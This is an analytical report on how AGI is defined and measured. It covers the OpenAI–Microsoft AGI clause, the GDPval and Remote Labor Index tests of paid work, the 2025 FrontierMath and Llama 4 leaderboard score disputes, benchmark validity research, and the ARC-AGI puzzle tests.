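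On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft also failed. The trial ended without reaching the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk said he would appeal, but DW quotes the judge as saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. An appeal against that finding would concern when Musk should have sued and would not address what GPT-4 could do.

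### Why the clause went

Microsoft said the April 2026 changes were meant to give both companies more flexibility and certainty. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) similarly suggests that they wanted clearer financial terms and the freedom to make deals with others. Neither explanation depends on how close AGI was, so removing the clause is not evidence that AGI had arrived or that the companies had given up on it.

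The clause's history suggests that AGI was a bad basis for a payment schedule. Both companies knew the technology well and could afford excellent lawyers. They tried a board decision, reportedly a profit threshold, and then an expert panel before settling on a date and a cap, which an accountant can check.

The companies may also have acted because AGI seemed near, which would make a clause that could stop billions of dollars in payments a serious problem for both. The published terms are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that nobody could agree on how to recognise AGI.

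Until April 2026, a claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI would also have been part of a financial dispute with Microsoft. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, its revenue payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

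## Tests of paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In autumn 2025, two teams published tests of whether AI can do paid work. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals on office tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns about the dangers of AI, and the data company Scale AI. Both tests bear on the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but they give very different impressions of how close AI is to meeting that definition. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the first half of 2026, did at least as well as professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects.

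### What the Charter's wording leaves open

The word "most" can refer to occupations, pay or hours. Suppose an economy has 60 carers earning $30,000 a year, 30 clerks earning $60,000 and 10 lawyers earning $200,000, all working the same hours. An AI outperforms the clerks and the lawyers but can't do care work. It has mastered two of the three occupations, which account for 68 percent of pay but only 40 percent of hours. Whether it counts as AGI depends on which measure "most" refers to.

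The answer also depends on whether physical work counts, which the Charter doesn't mention. Lifting a patient out of bed is economically valuable, so on a plain reading it counts. A system without a capable robot might then never qualify. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude physical work.

Prices make the criterion even harder to define. If a designer charges $200 for a logo and an AI can make an equally good one for $5, the AI has taken over work worth $200 at the old price but $5 at the new one. People may then move to work that machines do badly, and that work becomes a larger share of the economy. Discussing the Remote Labor Index in his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks whether AI's abilities will expand faster than the range of work in which people keep a comparative advantage. An AI could outperform people at most of the work they did in 2025 but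 not at most of the work they do in 2035.

It is also unclear whether the criterion concerns what AI could do or what employers use it for. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considers economic definitions of AGI indeterminate unless there is evidence that AI is replacing labour. On that view, no test of ability could be enough to show that the criterion has been met. But "outperform" most naturally describes how well a system does the work, and both tests measure that.

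### How GDPval works

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. From each, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label each task in an official list of occupational tasks as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. The 44 selected occupations include film editors and social workers.

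Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that the AI has to look up. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

Another expert in the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt against the human's work. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's work or rates the two as equal.

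A win-or-tie rate of 50 percent is slightly below parity. If experts call 20 percent of comparisons ties, two equally good professionals would each win 40 percent and have a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, since experts could sometimes guess the author from the style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored about 39 percent. GDPval is hard to dismiss as an advertisement for OpenAI, which published it even though a rival's model came first. But appearance affected the scores. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, including how they looked, its win rate rose by five points.

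Scores have risen quickly since then. By February 2026 the best rate was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For its next model, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores only from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As Brand and Burnham describe it, an AI judge compares models' work with other models' work, without seeing any human work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means it would win about 81 percent of comparisons between the two, but it doesn't show how often it would beat a professional.

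Even when a model's win rate is high, the need to check its work limits how much time it saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average, but reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the 61 percent that fall short, the average task takes 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, plus about 4 minutes for the model, or 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9 percent, with the same reviewing time, the work would be about 2.3 times as fast, and with a model that never fell short, it would be only 3.6 times as fast. Larger gains would require people to trust the work without checking it so thoroughly, which is closer to what the Charter means by "highly autonomous".

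### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, wanted whole projects from the real market. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that needed physical labour, took a long time to show results or were hard to evaluate on a web page. They recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each, and collected some less common kinds of project from elsewhere. They then cut the 550 projects to 240, which covered 23 categories.

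Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations showing their features. The average project took about 29 hours, and the median price was $200.

The AI receives the brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if most of them think that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

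Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the AI work failed. Two people who each rejected 97.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The team also rechecked every piece of AI work that had passed, which is a better safeguard.

Very few projects passed at first. The best system in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which passed 2.5 percent of projects, or six. GPT-5 managed 1.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8 percent. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Many failures were crude. One system delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and others drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

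The best rate on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent in February 2026. By July it had reached 15.8 percent, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen. OpenAI's launch page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no result from either the index or GDPval.

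Part of this rise came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham point out that the first models had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Much of the rise, however, seems to come from better models. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first models but scored only about 4 percent, and in the November ranking Fable 5.2 more than doubled the 17.9 percent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

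The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a prediction, not a measurement, and that the doubling has to stop because no score can exceed 100 percent. One more doubling would bring the score to about 83 percent.

### Why the scores differ so much

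The gap isn't a result of testing different models, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 took both tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Condition for success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Most evaluators think a client would accept it and that it is as good as the professional's |
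| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. A model that writes an excellent insurance report may be unable to tell whether its own animation matches the soundtrack. They also note that the index contains so much multimedia work partly because evaluators must be able to judge it by looking or listening.

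The size of the task also affects the score. GDPval gives the AI one well-defined piece of work with everything it needs to know, whereas a freelance project may require many files that fit together. Suppose a system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and so scores 95 percent on a test of single steps. If a project has 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error ruins the project, the system would complete about 36 percent of its projects (0.95²⁰).

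Under these assumptions, small improvements in the success rate per step greatly increase the share of projects completed. At 99 percent per step, the system would complete 82 percent of projects. Raising the automation rate from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would require raising the success rate per step from about 83 to 96 percent. Checking helps for the same reason. If the system caught and fixed half of its errors, it would complete 60 percent of projects instead of 36. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI on more than 6,000 text tasks and found mostly steady, broad progress, with little evidence of sudden jumps. Such steady progress on single tasks could still produce a steep rise in the share of whole projects completed.

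Results on office work show the same gap between completing part of a task and completing all of it. On AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from office projects lasting several weeks, Claude Fable 5 met more of the individual requirements than any other model but met all of them on just 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. An average score can hide this gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on the regular work of the researchers' own organisation, Epoch AI, and the best models averaged 65 percent. That could mean that most tasks were nearly finished or that about two-thirds were perfect.

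The 20-step calculation can't be the whole explanation, though. It implies that longer projects should fail more often, since a system that completes 36 percent of 20-step projects would complete only 13 percent of 40-step ones. On GDPval in 2025, win rates fell as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed. On the index, the type of work seems to matter more than the number of steps. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly.

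The tests also define success differently. In GDPval, an expert may prefer a flawed report because the human's is worse, or reject a usable one because the human's is better. GPT-5's usable work was often rejected. When other experts re-examined a sample of the comparisons it had lost, they rated its work "bad" or "catastrophic" only about 29 percent of the time. Most of their other ratings described the work as acceptable but weaker than the human's, or even as better. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of comparisons, so perhaps 18 percent of its work was unusable. If all its winning work was usable, it would have scored about 82 percent on a test of acceptability alone, more than twice its actual score. The stricter-sounding condition in the Remote Labor Index therefore can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly there, and the projects themselves must account for most of the gap.

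Scores also depend on how closely the grader looks. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on. A grader who didn't open the 3D model could easily have been impressed. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. The judge ranked AI models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing GDPval's experts with an AI judge, although documents are probably easier to judge than 3D models.

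### How well the tests fit the Charter

AI has arguably passed the Charter's test on GDPval's sample, where GPT-5.2 Pro beat experienced professionals outright in 60 percent of comparisons. But workers in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all American pay. Even a perfect score would therefore show that AI outperforms people at most work only if the sample also represented many other jobs.

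Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit most from advanced models. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and finance and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 percent. This approach may track the most advanced models better, but it fits the Charter less well, because the Charter is about most work.

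GDPval also omits much of the work in the occupations it covers, including conversations with colleagues, specialised company software and unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An employee who needed such detailed instructions for every task would not seem highly autonomous.

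The Remote Labor Index is a better test of autonomy, because the AI has to produce a finished project from a client's brief. But it covers a narrower part of the economy. It excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could score 100 percent and still do worse than humans at such work. Its standard for success is also lower than the Charter's in one respect, because the AI only has to match the professional. The best score is 41.3 percent, so AI does not yet match the professional on most of these projects.

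Brand and Burnham expect high scores on either test to change jobs without automating them completely. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do. The freelance market shows signs of such a shift. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published the same day as the November ranking, found that demand was moving between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies would benefit if people believed that AI creates work for freelancers. Even so, the study illustrates why an automation rate of 41 percent does not mean that clients will hire 41 percent fewer people.

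### Whether economic value measures intelligence

Paid work may be the wrong thing to measure, because economic value is not a cognitive property. A task's value depends on how many people can do it, what customers want and what the law requires. If lawyers' pay halved because law schools trained twice as many of them, an AI that could do legal work might cover a smaller share of the economy's value without having changed. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly takes intelligence, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that economic definitions, psychological profiles and tests of how efficiently a system learns measure different things.

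Mazeika and colleagues reply by comparing AI with the electronic calculator. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but lacked the general cognitive skills to do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been tailored to the test, would probably have many of those skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. On this view, economic value is only a way to choose a wide and demanding range of tasks, and success across the whole range is the evidence of intelligence.

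This is a good reply for a system that can do everything in the range. It is weaker for one that only has to do "most" work, as the Charter puts it, since a developer might reach 51 percent by training a model hard on the most common kinds of work. Keeping the test tasks secret makes this more difficult. The Remote Labor Index holds back 230 of its 240 projects, while OpenAI has published the 220 GDPval tasks behind its first results. But even with secret tasks, a developer could still train on thousands of similar projects.

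A low score is harder to interpret, because a system may fail for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. In one early setup for the index, models worked on computers that couldn't run Photoshop or some common 3D design software. They had to use less capable alternatives, which a talented designer would also have found difficult.

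## The score disputes of 2025: FrontierMath and Llama 4

Two disputes in 2025 showed that high scores can also mislead. OpenAI had reported a maths score that an outside tester could not match with the model OpenAI later released. Meta advertised a leaderboard rating earned by a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download. Nadella made his remark about benchmark hacking in February, between the two disputes.

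### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in models' training data. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. A month later OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, and reported a score of just over 25 percent.

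In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

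Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath in stages. Its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could name OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before the o3 demonstration in December. It then announced the partnership, but did not explain until January who owned the problems or who could see them. It also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

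Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Gary Marcus, a well-known AGI sceptic, accused OpenAI of designing the o3 presentation to make the company look closer to AGI than it was. OpenAI had not told Meyer whether it used its access in training o3. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have used the test problems without training on them, for example to decide which of several versions of a model to keep.

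Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10 percent. *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. It might also have used a different set of problems, since an early version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch AI tested o3 on 290.

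The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, those 45 answers alone would have given o3 about 16 percent on it.

Computing power is a more likely explanation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in the December demonstration that o3 passed 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power on each problem. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Both scores may therefore be accurate. OpenAI disclosed the special conditions, but anyone who saw only the headline number would have expected too much of the released model.

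There is little evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them should not need much computing power to repeat them. Later models also give some reassurance, because Epoch AI can compare their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on those whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the hardest part of the benchmark, where GPT-5 Pro solved eight of 48 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

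Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a fuller comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On the hardest problems, it solved 25 percent and 55 percent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's access seems to have helped these models little, but these results can't establish whether it helped o3, which OpenAI demonstrated before the set of withheld solutions was ready.

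Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, so the scores of 25 and 10 percent were both less exact than those disputing them implied.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time.

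Meta's launch announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of two models Meta released that day. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", and Meta did not explain that this was a different model from the Maverick people could download.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". LMArena nonetheless said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude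 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from Meta's competitors.

Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary on the release, calls the advertised results "fake". That seems too strong, because real visitors preferred the experimental version's answers. Meta was at fault for using the experimental version's rating to promote a different model.

Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, as replying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said users had noticed uneven quality because cloud services were still setting the models up. His denial did not address the leaderboard version, about which Meta said only that it experiments with many versions of its models.

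In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* quotes him as saying the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's, since a company can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the questions.

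LeCun may not have seen this firsthand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama and was leaving to start a company based on a different approach to AI. But the leaderboard episode supports his account for at least one benchmark. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

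### How a score can rise without a matching rise in ability

| Method | How it raises the score | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model has seen the questions, or close copies, in training | Critics suspected it in both cases, but nobody showed it |
| Tuning to the test | The developer adapts the model to whatever the test rewards | Meta customised a chat version for human voters |
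| Selecting the best variant | The developer tries many versions or runs and publishes the highest score | Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 |
| More computing effort | The model gets more computing power than customers normally use | OpenAI's 25 percent for o3 |
| Undisclosed differences | The developer tests one system and sells another without making this clear | Meta's rating for Maverick |

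Extra computing differs from the other methods because the model actually solves more problems. The score fairly measures what the model can do at a high price. It is misleading when people take it as a measure of the cheaper product, or when a company compares it with a competitor's score from a smaller budget.

Selection is harder to notice because every individual result can be genuine. Suppose a model's true average on a benchmark is 70 percent, and its scores across runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run has about a 16 percent chance of scoring 72 or more. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is 82 percent. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3 points, so the developer can publish 73 percent without having improved the model.

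If a competitor's model has a true average of 71 and its developer publishes a single run, the worse model will appear to lead by 2 points on average. More runs would increase the first developer's advantage only slowly, since the best of a hundred is only about 5 points above the mean. Researchers call it "benchmaxxing" when a developer reruns a test under varied conditions and publishes the best result. Publishing the average of all ten runs would remove the advantage, as would choosing the best version, testing it once more and counting only the new score.

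LMArena let companies select from many variants of a model, because they could test variants privately and withdraw any of them without its score being published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied records of 2 million contests and 243 models, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. The total was 43 including LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had tested none.

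To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error for the two identical submissions overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest of several scores takes advantage of that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical submissions would score about 17 points too high on average.

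More votes make each rating steadier. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which LMArena expects to disappear as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but it is weaker evidence than their experiment. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily.

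LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also separates real improvement from luck. If a company tests ten versions and one is better, choosing it improves the product, and helping companies do this is part of a benchmark's job. Only the lucky part of the winning score is misleading. This is a good point, and it means luck was probably a small part of Meta's 1417. The experimental version really was better at winning votes than the one Meta released. Willison is still dissatisfied, because a developer that can hide its weaker results has an incentive to keep submitting variants, and the public doesn't learn how its other attempts performed.

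Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of the *Leaderboard Illusion* team work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues say access was unfair because only favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test models under it, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

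The study also gives evidence of tuning. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of LMArena data. Raising that data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test designed to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The same data gave limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even so, tuning would be expected to produce a large gain on one kind of test and little improvement elsewhere.

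### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

A developer can report a score honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Bean and colleagues investigated this wider problem in a 2025 review of 445 papers. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts read the rest and make the final selection.

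Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 percent defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get, which can unintentionally distort a test. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

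Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a 3-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky run.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. If they reuse old data, they should explain its limits. They should check for contamination and keep some questions private, compare models with proper statistics, and study models' mistakes. They should also explain why success on the test is evidence of the ability.

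The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, and the review may miss benchmarks that companies publish outside academic conferences. Its advice is for people who design tests, while the disputes over o3 and Llama 4 were mainly about how developers used those tests. Even a perfectly designed leaderboard would have given a misleading rating if Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released.

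In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For capability tests, Desai and colleagues often found no such difference. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same ability.

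A record on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore weak evidence of progress in reasoning specifically. The tests may still be good, because a model that is good at reasoning may also know more. Several such records may also be weak evidence of general intelligence, since tests with different names may measure much the same thing.

### Ordinary adjustments and outside checks

Developers have a reasonable defence when their scores change. After OpenAI revised several results around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI. He was not surprised by the revisions, because the model, its computing budget and the grading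 method are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch.

Honest corrections should sometimes lower a developer's own score or raise a competitor's. If a company's revisions nearly always help its own models, it becomes more likely that the company chose them for that reason. Outsiders can check this only if companies say what they changed, a norm Chen would like the industry to adopt.

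Keeping problems private reduces the risk of contamination. By June 2026 Epoch AI had made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, and it normally bases its published scores on the private ones. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the private problems. Keeping problems private also doesn't stop a developer from running the test many times and publishing the best score.

Outside testing deals with more of the problem. Epoch AI found the gap between o3's two scores because it tested the model that customers could use. LMArena has also tightened its rules, though its September 2025 policy still allowed developers to test several private variants and receive the scores in confidence (LMArena, 2025). If a developer then released one of them, LMArena would mark its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. If the old votes stay in the calculation, new votes reduce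 the error in a lucky rating only gradually. An error of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about 1 point after another 27,000.

The site, now called Arena, published a policy in April 2026 that requires developers to confirm in writing that any model it rates before release is identical to the one they will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Under this rule, Meta could not have kept the 1417 rating after releasing a different version of Maverick.

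An independent tester still has to choose a harness and a computing budget, and these choices can affect the score more than any of the adjustments people argued about in 2025. For example, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test measured GPT-6 Astra at 63 percent with its standard harness and 99.9 percent with a more powerful one.

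## The ARC-AGI tests and what passing them shows

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 63 and 99.9 percent come from the third in a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and an annual contest. The tests matter to Nadella's charge of benchmark hacking because ARC Prize designed them to show how far AI still is from AGI. AI has now mastered all three, though the third only under some conditions, and ARC Prize is preparing a fourth.

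### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than skill at any particular task. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one practised for 100 hours and the other for 5,000. The first is the more efficient learner. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat both and still learn less efficiently than either. A test of intelligence in this sense has to use tasks that are new to whoever takes it, since a good result on a familiar task may only reflect practice.

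ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. "Any skill" is far more demanding than "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's Charter. No finite test can confirm that a system meets it, because a test can only reveal a skill that the system fails to learn. Efficiency also has to be measured in some unit, such as hours, money or moves, and a system can be more efficient than people by one unit and far less efficient by another.

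### From grid puzzles to games

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, describes a puzzle in which some pink squares form L-shapes. The rule is to copy the pink squares and add a yellow one wherever it would complete a two-by-two block. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and shapes, not language or schooling, and people need about 30 seconds for a typical one.

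Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power.

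The better score reflected a real advance, the arrival of models that reason step by step before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, reports that language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, introduced a second version with the same format but harder rules, which the solver often has to combine or apply in sequence. People take about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says the new puzzles were meant to resist brute-force search. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the average person's score at 60 percent. The fall in o3's score from 87.5 percent on the first version to 3 percent on the second exaggerates the change in difficulty, because the 3 percent comes from running the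 released o3, which OpenAI had tuned for speed, at medium effort.

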